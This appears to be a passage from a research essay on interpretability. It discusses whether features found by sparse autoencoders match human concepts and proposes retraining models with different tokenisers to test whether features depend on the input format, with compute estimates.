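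Peng and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect more overlap with human concepts. Suppose someone invents a single word for "tree beside a pavement". To describe a tree in a field, they need a second word to cancel the pavement, so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient. Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for sparse dictionaries and compare it with human languages, which share many basic concepts, such as rivers and knees.

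The proof shows that efficient dictionaries for one representation must agree if the representation consists of atomic features and uses them in enough combinations. It does not show that those features correspond to human words. People may have words for knees because they have knees, and a model with different sensors and actions might have a different set of efficient concepts. Existing vocabulary seems adequate for many variables in models trained on human text, but this is weak evidence that it would be adequate for models trained on, say, radar signals.

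### Swapping the interface

Researchers could test whether a feature depends on the tokeniser by training copies of one network that differ only in their tokeniser. They would then train sparse autoencoders on every copy and match the features by character or word. Repeated runs are especially important here because sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features if their random starting weights differ.

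| Where the feature appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nearly all runs with every tokeniser | It does not depend on these tokenisers |
| Nearly all runs with one tokeniser, few with others | The tokeniser encourages it |
| Some runs with each tokeniser | Ordinary variation between runs |

One tokeniser could keep weekday names such as "Wednesday" whole, and another could split them into pieces, such as Wed | nes | day. If separate states for the seven days still appeared at the last piece of each split name, single-token names could not have caused them.

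A feature that survives this test may still come from the input format rather than the world. For example, base-10 periods in number representations can appear with different tokenisers, but they depend on the numeral system, which is also part of the input format. A researcher would therefore have to vary each part of the format that could plausibly produce the feature.

The computation needed for retraining limits the size of the models that can be tested this way. A common estimate for training a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Comparing four tokenisers with five runs each, at a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens per run, takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. A single run with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 2,600 times as much. The experiment is practical for small models, but its results may not apply to large ones. The outlier patches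 in DINOv2, for example, appeared only in the larger versions.

TokSuite's 14 models provide a controlled comparison of tokenisers, though measuring ordinary variation between runs would require more runs with each tokeniser. Giving a trained model a new tokeniser and continuing training would take less compute. But the model would start with representations it formed under the old tokeniser, so a feature that survived might be left over from the earlier training.

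Changing sensors is harder still, because the new data may not exist. Researchers can convert recorded robot movements from bins to FAST tokens, but they can't recover touch signals from a gripper that had no touch sensors. To test the effect of adding touch, they would have to record the demonstrations again.
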